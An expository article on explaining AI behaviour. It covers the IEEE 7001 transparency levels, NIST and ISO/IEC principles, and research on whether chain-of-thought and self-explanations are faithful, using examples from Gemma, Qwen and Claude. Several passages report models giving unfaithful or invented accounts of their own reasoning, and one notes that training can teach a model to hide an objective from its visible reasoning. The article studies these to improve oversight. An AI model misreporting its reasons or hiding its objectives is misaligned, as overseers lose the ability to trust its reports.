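# What counts as an effective explanation of an AI system's activity

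## What it means to explain something an AI system has just done

An explanation of an AI system's activity answers the question of why the system did what it did. People ask for one when a chatbot gives a strange reply or a bank's software turns down a loan. Explainable AI, the research field that tries to supply such answers, goes back to the expert systems of the 1970s. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, reviewed the field and found that it still had no agreed terminology and no agreed criteria for judging an explanation.

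Someone who asks for an explanation of an AI system often cares about its recent activity, meaning a particular action, answer or decision, rather than the technology in general. IEEE 7001, a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, calls for a brief and immediate explanation of this activity but does not specify how to tell a good explanation from a bad one.

### A wrong answer about three lines of code

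Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested explanations of model behaviour by editing prompts and running the model again. In one of their cases the prompt asked Gemma-3-27B, a language model from Google, to explain a 50-line animation script. The script contained this function:

```
function randomNum(max, min) {
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
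}
```

Gemma's reply gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, but the correct range is 2 to 11. In this call, max is 10 and min is 2. Math.random() returns a number that is at least 0 and less than 1, according to Mozilla's *Math.random()* reference page. Multiplying that number by max gives a number from 0 up to, but not including, 10. Math.floor rounds the result down to a whole number from 0 to 9, and adding min gives a whole number from 2 to 11.

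Gemma's wrong answer would have been right for the function that the names max and min suggest. Mozilla also publishes that function, which is the usual way to get a random whole number between two limits. It multiplies by max − min, where this script multiplies by max, so with limits of 2 and 10 it returns 2 to 9.

Karvonen and colleagues collected 30 responses to the same prompt and found the error in 26. They then renamed the two parameters to a and b, changed nothing else, and found the error in only one of 30 new responses. They counted a response that gave no range as free of the error. Gemma could evidently do the arithmetic even under the old names, since it usually traced each step correctly and then wrote a summary that contradicted the steps.

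### Five answers to "why did you say that?"

Suppose the person who got the wrong range asks Gemma why it said that. In conversation, people would accept any of the replies below as an answer, but each is based on a different interpretation of the question.

| Answer | Wording | The question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Restatement | "The function picks a random number starting at 2 and stopping short of 10." | Why is that true? |
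| Plain reason | "I went by the parameter names max and min instead of tracing the arithmetic." | What led you to it? |
| Counterfactual | "With the names a and b, I would almost certainly have given the right range." | What would have changed it? |
| Internal account | "While processing the function I represented it as a random integer between min and max, and the summary came from that." | What went on inside the network? |
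| Raw log | "14:02:07 prompt in, 50-line script; 14:02:08 generation start, temperature 1.0; 14:02:19 reply out, 'between 2 and 9'." | What happened, and when? |

The restatement and the log are only illustrations. A restatement suits a person who trusts the answer and wants to learn about the function. Here it only repeats the error, but it would often be what the person wanted if the answer were correct.

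The plain reason closely paraphrases a short explanation that Karvonen and colleagues published. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, not Gemma, ran the experiments and drew the conclusion, which the researchers then put in the first person. The explanation is only roughly right. According to the fuller record of the same investigation, Gemma did trace the arithmetic, and the error depended on having both names together. The error fell to about 7% of responses when min was changed to "offset" and max was kept, and to about 17% when max was changed to "a" and min was kept.

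A counterfactual changes the input or situation to ask whether the behaviour would have been different. The wording of the one in the table is invented, but the result it describes was measured. For someone who wants to avoid the error next time, it can be more useful than the plain reason. Someone who learned only that the names caused the error might keep them and add a code comment saying what the parameters actually do. When the researchers tried that, the error persisted in about 73% of responses. The same answer is close to a contrastive explanation, which is an account of why the system did one thing rather than a named alternative (here, 2 to 9 rather than 2 to 11).

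The internal account is only partly real. Karvonen and colleagues applied a natural-language autoencoder to this case. This tool puts a network's internal activity into words, and its output included the phrase "likely generating a random integer between min and max". The step from that internal state to the wrong summary was added for illustration. The researchers advise treating causal claims from such tools as suggestive only. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adds that a check on such an explanation must be capable of refuting it, because otherwise almost any explanation would pass.

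The log gives no reason for what the system did, but an activity record (a time-stamped log of a system's inputs, decisions and actions) still matters to anyone who has to establish what happened. The renaming experiment, for example, required the exact prompt.

Designers have long had to deal with the ambiguity of "why". MYCIN, a medical advice program of the 1970s, let users type WHY when it asked them for information. Because the word could have several meanings, the program first printed its interpretation of the question, as *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues) describes. For robots, *Explaining in Time* (Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2021) separates requests for the cause of an action from requests for its purpose and for its justification under social norms. It discusses a patrol robot near Los Angeles that kept working after a bystander to a fight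 pressed its buttons to try to call the police. "Why didn't you call them?" might be a question about how the buttons were wired, about the robot's job, which was to discourage littering, or about what entitles a machine to ignore a person in distress.

### Why nobody can simply look the reason up

MYCIN could answer WHY because its reasons were stored as text. Experts had supplied its knowledge as if-then rules, and during a consultation the program built a "history tree" of its goals, the rules it tried for each goal, and whether each rule succeeded or why it failed. When it asked whether a patient had caught an infection in hospital and the doctor typed WHY, the program printed the rule it was using. A neural network such as Gemma has no stored reasons, such as "went by the parameter names", to print. Its behaviour comes from numbers adjusted by training on large amounts of data, not from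 rules written by its developers, and it produces each word of a reply through billions of computations with those numbers. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a post by the AI company Anthropic, calls the strategies that models learn this way inscrutable to their developers. When a person asks for the reason behind an answer, the network produces more text by the same process that produced the answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues, following Sarkar, that the network does this without access to information about that process.

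A stored list of reasons also has gaps. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* describes a MYCIN rule against prescribing tetracycline to children under eight. The program could cite the rule but could not explain that it exists because the drug settles in developing bones and blackens the permanent teeth. It also could not justify the order of its questions, which often depended on the order in which someone had entered the rules.

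### Kinds of explanation

An explanation of one act, such as "The names led Gemma astray on randomNum", differs from a claim about the whole system, such as "Gemma goes by names rather than arithmetic", which experiments on one script cannot establish. The distinction is not sharp, because even the explanation of one act rests on a rate. With the same misleading names, 26 out of 30 responses made the error, so the names made it likely but not certain.

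A post hoc explanation is one that the system or a separate tool produces after the behaviour. Every answer in the table is post hoc except the log, which is recorded as events happen. Some researchers prefer to design models that people can understand without a separate explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that someone still has to verify the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable".

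A self-explanation is an explanation that a model gives of its own behaviour in words. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes an inaccurate one. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. Asked how it got the answer, the model replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method children learn at school. But when the researchers traced the computation inside the network, they found two parallel paths. One estimated a sum near 92, the other fixed the last digit as 5, and together they gave 95. The researchers attribute the mismatch to the model learning to explain by imitating explanations in its training data, and learning to add by a different process. Their tracing method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they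 tried.

A chain of thought is the reasoning that a language model writes out before its final answer. Like a later explanation, it can miss the cause of the answer, though it can look like a more direct view of that cause because it comes first. In another case from Karvonen and colleagues, a prompt asked Qwen3-8B to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* every time, and in its chain of thought it attributed the choice to the show being a big hit. Moving the show from the top of the list to the bottom cut the picks from all 30 responses to 4 out of 30.

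Feature attribution scores how much each part of the input contributed to an output, often as a heat map over the words. For randomNum, a useful map would presumably highlight max and min. But as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, such maps are based on the assumption that the parts of the input contribute independently, and here they do not. Changing max alone lowered the error rate by about 70 percentage points, and changing min alone lowered it by about 80. Independent contributions would add up to about 150 points, which is more than the original error rate of 87%.

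### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation faithful when it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible when people find it convincing. An explanation can easily have one property without the other. "The rest of that long script distracted me" is a plausible excuse for the randomNum error, but it is false, because Gemma made the error in about 93% of responses when it was given the function with no other code around it. A complete printout of the network's arithmetic would be faithful but would convince nobody.

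An explanation that is plausible but not faithful can do harm. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with such an explanation, and takes it for the model's actual reasoning. They describe this as possibly the worst case, and if they are right, the judge would be better off with no explanation than with a persuasive wrong one. They argue that people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by inspecting it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Readers' ratings therefore measure plausibility, even when researchers collect them to measure something else.

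Faithfulness also comes in degrees. An explanation short enough to use has to leave something out, so Jacovi and Goldberg expect that strict faithfulness will probably never be found in practice, and they want researchers to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for its purpose. The plain reason for the randomNum error, for example, is right about the names but wrong about the skipped arithmetic. That may be enough for a programmer who only wants to know what to rename, but it would not be enough for a researcher trying to find where in the response the error enters.

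### Four views and three disputes

People can accept all these definitions and still disagree about what makes an explanation adequate. Some hold that it must state the real cause, so an unfaithful explanation fails even if people receive it well. Others hold that it must suit the person asking, because stakeholders (people or groups with their own reasons for wanting an explanation, such as users or accident investigators) need different things from it. A third group asks whether the explanation helps someone predict or act. They usually measure this by simulatability, which is how well someone given the explanation can predict the system's behaviour on other inputs. People concerned with accountability think an explanation should give a rejected loan applicant grounds to contest the decision and auditors a record to check.

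Much of the disagreement is about factual questions that researchers have not settled. They dispute whether a model's own account of what it did can be believed. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) reports that a change of framing can change what models report about themselves while their functional state stays the same, whereas *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that the best models' self-explanations corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions that observers made without them. Researchers are also uncertain whether people benefit from brief, immediate explanations of the kind specified in IEEE 7001. The tests used to grade explanations may not agree either, so the same answer about randomNum could count as good on one test and bad on another.

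## What the IEEE 7001 transparency standard requires

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association, published IEEE 7001-2021, its standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, in March 2022. IEEE (2022) lists Alan Winfield, a professor of robotics at the University of the West of England, as chair of the working group and dates its approval of the project to December 2016. Two months later, Winfield wrote in Robohub's *The infrastructure of life part 2* (2017) that the aim was for people to always be able to find out why an autonomous system made a particular decision. For example, if a care robot does something unexpected, its user should be able to ask "why did you just do that?" and get an intelligible reply. That question later became one of the standard's levels of transparency for users.

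### Systems and stakeholders

The standard applies to systems that can make their own decisions in response to input, with varying degrees of human oversight. IEEE gives automated vehicles and care robots as physical examples, and medical diagnosis systems and chatbots as software examples, so a chatbot running on Gemma would be covered. The standard also covers systems that use machine learning, and their training data. It does not cover how transparent systems are to each other.

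Like other standards, IEEE 7001 is voluntary unless a regulation requires it, though a contract can make compliance a commercial necessity (Winfield and Studley, 2023, *On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI*).

Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, described the draft shortly before IEEE approved it. They divide the stakeholders into five groups:

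- Users need a simple way to understand what the system is doing and why.
- The general public and bystanders need to know that they are dealing with a machine, and what data it collects about them.
- Safety certifiers need evidence of how the designers tested the system.
- Accident investigators need an activity record, which at the higher levels includes the system's reasons for its main decisions.
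- Lawyers and expert witnesses draw on what the other groups receive, and also need evidence of how the company manages quality and ethical risk.

Each group has its own scale from 0 to 5. A system complies if it reaches level 1 for just one group, so Winfield and colleagues warn that simply calling a system "compliant" would be misleading. They want assessors to report a level for every group.

### The levels for users

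The middle column below follows the wording of the August 2021 draft. *Mind The Gap* (Schor, Norval and colleagues, 2024) used that draft in a study of designers and reported no significant differences between it and the published standard on the points it studied. The right-hand column gives Winfield and colleagues' (2021) shorter version for robots.

| Level | Any autonomous system | Robots |
|---|---|---|
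| 0 | Little or no transparency | None |
| 1 | Accessible information, including scenarios and general principles of operation | A user manual on how the robot will behave in different circumstances |
| 2 | Interactive training material | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation |
| 3 | "a brief and immediate explanation of the system's most recent activity" | A "why did you just do that?" function that answers in displayed or spoken text |
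| 4 | A brief and immediate explanation of the system's activity in a given situation | A "what would you do if … ?" function |
| 5 | A continuous explanation of the behaviour, adapted to the user's needs and context | Not defined |

The levels for users are not cumulative, so a designer can offer level 3 without a manual. Winfield and colleagues recommend an ethical risk assessment to decide which levels a system needs. In their two worked examples, a robot teddy bear and a vacuum cleaner for hospitals, users get only levels 1 and 2. The vacuum cleaner has few behaviours, and lights and sounds already indicate them. The standard's appendices recommend more levels for systems with more at stake, with levels 1 to 3 for a credit scoring system and levels 1 to 4 for a medical diagnosis system.

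The robot version of level 3 is more specific than the general one. It includes the word "why", so describing what the robot did would not be enough. The general version uses only the word "explanation" and sets no limit in words or seconds for "brief and immediate". "Most recent activity" is also easier to apply to a robot, whose last action might be a single movement. In the randomNum example, the most recent activity was a whole reply about a 50-line script, but the user wanted to know about one number in it.

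In that example, the counterfactual about the names a and b answers a what-if question. Level 4 covers such questions, so a system that meets only level 3 does not have to offer the counterfactual.

### A definition that includes truth and a test that does not

IEEE 7001 defines transparency as a transfer of information from a system or its designers to a stakeholder. The information must be truthful and relevant to the causes of some action, decision or behaviour. It must also be presented at a level of abstraction and in a form that are meaningful to the stakeholder.

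Winfield and colleagues' 2021 version used "honest" where the later text has "truthful". They explained that "honest" ruled out anything false or deceptive, so the change may make little practical difference. "Truthful" is still the better word for a language model, because a model such as Gemma can give a false account of its own behaviour without intending to deceive.

An explanation can be "relevant to the causes" without stating the main cause, since it could mention only one minor factor. Schor and colleagues interviewed a software engineer who described how a malicious colleague could abuse this freedom. If there were three or four reasons for refusing a loan, the colleague could follow the specification to the letter and show the applicant whichever reason would cause the most offence.

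According to Winfield and colleagues, the assessor only has to determine whether the property that each level requires is "demonstrably present". For level 3, the assessor checks whether the system has a function that explains its most recent activity.

The test can be read as including the definition's requirement that transparency be truthful, in which case a function that gives false explanations would provide no transparency. Winfield and colleagues do write that false or deceptive information cannot comply, but they describe no procedure for finding out whether an explanation is false. In *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*, Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025) examined how the standard's appendix assesses a medical diagnosis system and found nothing on how anyone could know that an explanation matches the actual reason.

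### The randomNum answers under both

The previous section gave five possible answers to a user who asks Gemma why it gave the wrong range. The answers vary widely in how well they meet the standard's criteria.

| Answer | Brief and immediate? | Truthful? | Relevant to the causes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restatement | Yes | No, it repeats the wrong range | No |
| Plain reason | Brief, but immediate only if nobody checks it | Partly: right about the names, wrong about the arithmetic | Yes |
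| Counterfactual | Brief, but someone had to measure it first | Yes | Yes |
| Internal account | Brief, but needs a separate tool | Partly invented | Possibly |
| Raw log | Yes | Yes, if the logging works | Only as a record of the input and settings |

The log would probably fail on form, since a list of times and settings would help few users. An assessor might also reject the restatement because it describes the function without mentioning what Gemma did.

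An answer can look right and still fail the definition. Suppose Gemma replied, "I saw that the names were misleading, but I didn't want to criticise your code." This invented reply is short and polite, would take a second or two to produce, and names a cause. Karvonen and colleagues tested that cause and rejected it as the main reason, because Gemma still described the range incorrectly in about 43% of responses when explicitly asked to find bugs in the function. An assessor who checked only for the presence of an explanation function would pass the reply.

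Speed makes the problem worse for a language model. The plain reason and the counterfactual are credible because researchers changed the prompt and collected new responses. Gemma could write the same two sentences immediately without running an experiment, and the user would see no difference. MYCIN did not have this difficulty because it had stored rules.

Winikoff and colleagues suggest a check that an assessor could add. The assessor would find two situations in which the system behaves differently and ask for an explanation of the behaviour. If the explanation refers only to things the two situations have in common, it has left out whatever made the difference. The original script and the renamed one are such a pair. "I multiplied by the first parameter and added the second" is true of both scripts, so it cannot explain why the error almost disappeared when the names changed.

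### Why the working group chose a generic threshold

Winfield and colleagues argue that transparency can be measured, even though it is not a physical property like energy consumption, because people can recognise different amounts of it. After an accident, for example, an investigator may have a detailed timeline of events or may be unable to discover anything. The working group turned such differences into thresholds that a system either meets or does not. It settled on five levels as a compromise, since more levels would have given a finer scale but made neighbouring levels harder to tell apart.

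The thresholds also had to work for everything from robot toys to loan software. The working group therefore wrote an "umbrella" standard and left the details to later standards for particular fields, such as vehicles or healthcare. It also decided that the higher levels should require more than most well-designed systems could do at the time, to push designers to improve. Winfield and colleagues think a low score is useful too, because it shows what a machine learning system cannot explain.

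This is a reasonable argument for a first standard. A buyer can put "level 3 for users" in a contract, and a supplier can hardly claim to meet it with a product that has no explanation function. The argument is much weaker support for treating level 3 as evidence that the explanations are good.

### Difficulties the working group admitted

One difficulty was whether to ask for explanations at all. Unlike a log, an explanation puts events in context, so the system adds its own interpretation of what happened. Winfield and colleagues note that this can introduce biases or errors. But IEEE SA's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* points out that logs from the simple event recorders in driverless cars showed what went wrong in an accident but not why.

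The working group also had trouble foreseeing what each stakeholder would want transparency for. Without knowing the purpose, the group found it hard to decide what to require or how to measure compliance. This probably explains much of the gap between the definition and the test, since nobody writing a standard for all autonomous systems can know each person's purpose in advance.

Explanations can also make people too confident in a model, as explanation tools did in a study that Winfield and colleagues cite. They also mention that explanations can conflict with privacy and security. For example, the robot teddy bear might reveal personal information about a child while explaining what it did.

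Levels 3 and 4 went beyond the robotics of 2021. Winfield and colleagues say that some of the higher levels relied on techniques not yet developed enough to apply readily, such as those for answering "why" and "what if" questions.

For some kinds of software this is no longer true. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) studies programs that choose their actions from explicit beliefs, goals and plans. In one example, an agent that wants coffee can use a staff card to get it free from the kitchen, go to a colleague's office if she is in, or pay at a shop. It fetches its own card and goes to the kitchen. Asked why it fetched its own card, it gives six factors, including that the colleague was out and that it preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee. Asked why it fetched its own card instead of someone else's, it gives only two, that its own card was available and that it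 preferred to use that one. The answers can be brief, immediate and faithful together because they come from a record of what the agent did and from its explicit plan, which a neural network lacks.

### What designers thought of the levels

Between September and December 2021, Schor and colleagues asked designers about the standard's draft transparency levels. They used the standard's broad definition of "designers", which covers developers, managers and others who build or run autonomous systems. They surveyed 40 people and interviewed 22 of them. Of the 36 who answered, 30 agreed that transparency for users was important, and 23 of 36 thought it was difficult to design.

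In the interviews, each designer considered one scenario from the standard and one level between 1 and 3. The scenarios were a video website that moderates its creators' content and a lender that uses a credit scoring system. IEEE 7001 recommends all three levels for both. Only 4 of the 22 designers thought their level was appropriate, 11 thought it was appropriate under certain conditions, and 7 did not think it was appropriate. In the survey, 10 of 40 respondents said they were likely to provide level 3 in future.

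Over half of the interviewees objected that the levels did not contain enough information to implement. One said of level 3 that explaining a decision in simple language made sense but was "incredibly abstract", and wanted to know what the interface would look like. Another asked, "which granularity do you go for?" That is a fair question, because "I went by the names" and "I traced the arithmetic correctly and then wrote a summary that followed the names" both explain the activity behind the randomNum error, and the wording of level 3 gives no reason to prefer either.

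A data scientist thought that an explanation given after a moderation decision would often frustrate video creators, who could have made a different video if they had known the criteria beforehand. Level 1, which describes how the system works in general, may therefore be more useful to them than level 3.

An engineer with 30 years' experience said of level 1 that he could not answer yes or no to whether he had provided "accessible information", because the level did not specify who the users were or what they needed to know. This is the most serious objection, since the standard's levels are meant to be testable. But it is only one person's view, and a better check would be to have several assessors score the same system independently and see how often they agree.

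The survey also tested whether each level is harder to provide than the one before. Either 31 or 32 people rated each level. Six of them called level 1 difficult, compared with 16 for level 2, 11 for level 3, 12 for level 4 and 26 for level 5. As many people called level 3 easy as difficult, which is surprising because the working group considered it beyond the state of the art in robotics. Some respondents may have been thinking of simpler software, or of a function that displays a reason without guaranteeing that it is correct.

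Schor and colleagues did not set out to assess the standard as a whole. They say that standards are not design manuals, so a lack of detailed design advice is not necessarily a failure, but they think designers should be able to tell what the levels mean in practice. The sample also limits the results, since most participants worked in France or elsewhere in Europe, many came through the lead researcher's networks, and only 18% of the interviewees were native English speakers. With 22 people spread over three levels and two scenarios, the study provides little evidence about level 3 on its own. It also recorded only the opinions of people who build systems, so user studies are needed to find out whether level 3 helps the people who use them.

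### How ISO/IEC and NIST treat quality

Other official documents deal more directly with the difference between having an explanation and having a good one. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its approach in 2021. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, separate these requirements:

- Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
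- Meaningful: the intended audience can understand them.
- Explanation Accuracy: they correctly reflect how the system produced the output.
- Knowledge Limits: the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

Like the IEEE test, the first principle sets no measure of quality. Gemma's invented excuse about not wanting to criticise the code would satisfy this principle and would probably count as meaningful too, but it would fail on accuracy. Phillips and colleagues also distinguish the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of the decision, so a system can accurately explain a wrong answer. The user who received the wrong range needs that kind of explanation.

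NIST's principles allow explanations to be brief. The US weather alert "Tornado Warning: Take Action!" leaves out why forecasters issued the warning, but a short message suits a wide audience that has to act quickly. The principles set no minimum for explanation accuracy, and in 2021 researchers were still developing ways to measure it.

The technical specification TS 6254 (ISO/IEC, 2025), from two international standards bodies that work together on information technology, is more permissive about truth. It distinguishes a rationale, which identifies what actually affected a decision, from a justification, which gives sufficient grounds for the decision without any claim about what affected it. Either counts as an explanation if it is expressed in a way that people can understand.

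This allows explanations like Claude 3.5 Haiku's inaccurate account of how it added 36 and 59. The carrying method it described is a good justification for answering 95, but a false rationale, because the model did not reach the answer that way. A user who cannot tell a rationale from a justification may mistake the justification for the cause of the answer.

ISO/IEC also accepts that an explanation for end users can put comprehension and control ahead of faithfulness to the system's inner workings. Its example is an explanation that picks out, from several inputs that influenced a decision, the ones the user can do something about. This seems sensible as long as the chosen inputs really influenced the decision.

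User testing is another way to judge an explanation's quality. *Notice and explanation*, part of the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, asked for brief explanations, given with the decision or soon after it, much as level 3 does. It also said developers should assess these explanations through research on users' experiences, including user testing.

### Revision and use with language models

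IEEE still lists the 2021 edition as active and shows no current project under its working group, so no revision seems to be under way. Nobody appears to have published an assessment of a language-model agent against the standard's levels for users.

Winikoff and colleagues applied their own scoresheet to ChatGPT. They asked it to recommend activities in a city and then asked for several kinds of explanation. It answered the different questions quite well, though they had expected it to do poorly. However, they found no information on what, if anything, made its explanations reflect the actual reasons, so they concluded that users could not rely on them. No one else has used the scoresheet, and others might score ChatGPT differently.

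If the test were only whether the required functions are present, ChatGPT would probably reach levels 3 and 4, since it answers "why did you say that?" and "what would you say if…?" within seconds. The working group expected those levels to require new explanation techniques. Chatbots can now provide both functions, but the problem of ensuring that their explanations are true remains unsolved.

The phrase "most recent activity" is ambiguous for agents that carry out long tasks. If an agent works for several hours and then deletes a file, the phrase could refer to the deletion or the whole task, and the two need very different explanations. If the agent passed part of the work to other agents, what counts as the system's activity may also depend on which agents belong to the system. IEEE 7001 covers the interaction of subsystems within one autonomous system but not the transparency of one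 system to another, so an assessor would first have to decide whether a team of agents is one system or several.

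## The view that an explanation must state the real cause

IEEE 7001 defines transparency as truthful but gives assessors no way to check whether an explanation is true. People who think an explanation must state the real cause consider that check the most important. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) apply this view to language models in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. They accept that a chain of thought helps people communicate with a model and monitor it, but argue that nobody should treat it as an explanation of the model's behaviour without further checks.

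### Why a false explanation can be worse than none

Barez and colleagues imagine a self-driving car whose vision system detects a cyclist but misclassifies them as a static sign. The car's chain of thought reads "no obstacles ahead". Engineers who believed this might spend weeks looking for a fault in the cameras when the error was in the classification. Without the report, they would probably have started with the sensor data, which does show the cyclist.

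A false explanation can also give users the wrong level of trust. Suppose a medical model bases a recommendation on a spurious correlation in its training data but gives plausible clinical reasons for it. A doctor who might have double-checked the recommendation on its own is less likely to do so after reading those reasons, even though the doctor has more cause for doubt than usual.

Even a merely vague explanation can have this effect. *Why Is the Current XAI Not Meeting the Expectations?*, an opinion piece in *Communications of the ACM*, discusses a heat map meant to show why a system had diagnosed pneumonia. The map highlighted a large part of one quadrant of a lung. The doctor could not tell whether the system had responded to a cloudy patch, the outline of the heart or some texture left by the scanner. People in this position tend to assume that the system used the feature they would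 have used themselves.

Some researchers reply that a reasonable explanation is valuable even if the model reached its answer another way. A doctor can check textbook reasons against the patient, and if they hold up, the diagnosis is probably right. This reply is good for questions about the diagnosis but much weaker for questions about the system, because the doctor cannot tell from textbook reasons whether a shortcut the model used will fail on the next patient. Barez and colleagues similarly warn that such explanations can hide systematic errors.

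People also give plausible but inaccurate reasons for their own decisions, as psychologists have known since the 1970s. Barez and colleagues still defend a higher standard for machines. In critical fields, others can check a person's account against documents, whereas people often use a chain of thought without any such check. Training can also teach a model to keep an objective out of its written reasoning, which people are not normally raised to do. Their best argument is that researchers may examine a model's internals, which law and morality forbid them to do to a person. It is reasonable to set a higher standard where better evidence is available.

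### Four criteria, tested on a triangle

For Barez and colleagues, an explanation is faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they combined to guide the decision. They break this down into causal relevance, causal dependence, completeness and soundness. Their example is a chain of thought about the perimeter of a right-angled triangle, shortened here:

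1. The two short sides are 5 cm and 12 cm.
2. 5² + 12² = 169.
3. The longest side is √169 = 13 cm.
4. The perimeter is 5 + 12 + 13 = 30 cm.

A step is causally irrelevant if the model gives the same answer when someone replaces the step with its negation. For example, a researcher could change step 3 to "The longest side is not 13 cm" and let the model continue from there. If it still answers 30 cm, step 3 is irrelevant. Changing the step to "The longest side is 14 cm" would give a clearer result, because a model that uses the step should then answer 31 cm.

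This check can miss a step that contributed to the answer, or wrongly count one that didn't. A network often has several routes to the same result, and when researchers block one, another can take over. Barez and colleagues describe a model that still gave 12 as the square root of 144 after researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12", and they count the step as irrelevant. But a step can contribute to an answer even if the model could have reached it another way, just as one of two people pushing a car may be doing real work even if the other could have managed alone. An edited step may also be so unlike anything the model would write that the answer changes because the text is strange, not because the original step mattered.

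Another method removes the information in a step from the model itself, without changing the text. Šekrst (2026), in *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest*, summarises a study that did this and found that some steps affected the prediction and others did not.

Causal dependence requires the conclusion to result from the stated reasoning and not from something else. Suppose the prompt also contains the incorrect line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm". A model may copy this into step 4 and answer 32 cm without mentioning where the number came from. Steps 1 to 3 are still correct, but they did not lead to 32. Removing the line from the prompt would reveal this, because the answer would change back to 30. Experiments with planted hints work in the same way.

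Completeness requires the account to disclose every critical cause, but not every computation. The answer copied from the hint fails this requirement too. So would an answer from a model that had seen the 5-12-13 triangle so often in training that it recalled the third side without calculating it. This failure would be harder for a reader to notice, because the model's four steps would be correct and consistent. Barez and colleagues say that only examining the network's internal activity can detect such shortcuts.

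Soundness means that the reasoning meets the standards of its field, such as logic or law. For example, a model may work out the longest side of a right triangle as 16 cm, then add "the hypotenuse length of 13" and give the correct perimeter. Anyone who followed the written steps would get 33 cm, so the correct answer must have come from computation missing from those steps. A reader can notice the mismatch without access to the model.

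Soundness does not fit well with the other criteria. Barez and colleagues say that it is not a strict requirement, because a model can itself reason badly, but they also call all four criteria jointly necessary. The first claim is the better guide for explaining a system's mistakes. Gemma made its randomNum error because its summary followed the parameter names instead of its own arithmetic, so a correct explanation of the error has to describe unsound reasoning.

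### How often researchers rely on chain of thought

To find out how common this reliance is, Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 papers from April 2024 to June 2025 that were at least eight pages long and mentioned chain of thought in their abstracts. They used GPT-4o to read excerpts from each paper and assign it to one of five levels, from no claim about interpretability to a safety argument that depends on visible reasoning. They instructed GPT-4o to identify which of the paper's claims would become false if chains of thought did not reflect a model's computation.

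In 21.7% of the papers, a central claim would fail. Most of these (18.6% of all papers) relied on chain of thought within a method, for example by reading it to diagnose a model's errors. The other 3.1% relied on it for safety or deployment. A further 15.2% presented chains of thought to readers as explanations but based no other claim on them. Reliance was more common in medicine (14 of 35 papers, or 40%) and autonomous systems (14 of 37, or 38%) than in law and finance (3 of 13, or 23%). The overall share did not decline during the period.

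The 21.7% figure is probably too high. A human annotator classified 100 of the papers without seeing GPT-4o's labels, and the two agreed to within one level on 80% of them. But GPT-4o placed ten papers in the top two levels that the annotator placed lower. If the sample resembled the full set, GPT-4o would have placed about 22 of the 100 papers in those levels, so nearly half of those labels may have been wrong. Nine of the ten disputed papers used chains of thought in their methods but did not explicitly claim that these explained the model.

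The medical figure may be more reliable because the researchers added automated and manual checks for the high-stakes fields. But it is based on only 35 papers, so the true rate could easily be 15 percentage points higher or lower. The survey also measures what researchers write, which may differ from what hospitals and carmakers do.

Barez and colleagues also looked at 276 papers with interpretability as a central goal. Only 20 used chain of thought as the explanation itself, and 165 did not use it at all. Specialists in explanation may therefore be more cautious about chain of thought than people who build systems for other purposes.

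### How researchers could tell that Claude did not carry the 1

After adding 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly said that it had carried the 1. This case illustrates how much work it takes to establish a real cause.

To trace what happened inside the network, Lindsey and colleagues built a replacement model that imitates Claude but has 30 million "features" in place of many of its internal parts. A feature often responds to one recognisable thing, such as a number that ends in 9. For a given prompt, they drew a graph of which features had affected which others, then removed the features that contributed little to the answer. They learned what the arithmetic features did by checking their activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

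The graph for 36 + 59 had an approximate path and an exact one. On the approximate path, a feature for adding something near 57 led to one for adding something near 36 to something near 60, and then to one for a sum near 92. The exact path dealt only with the last digit. A feature for a number ending in 9 led to one for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9, and then to one for a sum that ends in 5. Together, the two results give 95, the number nearest 92 that ends in 5.

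Claude's account was partly right, since the exact path did combine the 6 and the 9. But Claude also described carrying a 1 and adding the tens separately, neither of which appears in the paths the researchers found, and it left out the estimate. Barez and colleagues describe accounts of this type as "lossy, not false", which seems too generous here because Claude added steps as well as leaving one out.

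Claude might have used one method for the bare sum and another in conversation, where it gave its explanation, so the researchers also traced the conversational prompt. They found the same features. A bigger worry was that the graph describes the replacement model, which imitates Claude imperfectly. The researchers therefore changed the activity of features inside Claude itself and observed what it wrote.

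In their published test of the addition feature, the researchers used a different prompt, a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Claude had to predict the year, which it could get by adding 36 to 1959, and the feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active. When the researchers replaced that feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The feature therefore does help determine the last digit.

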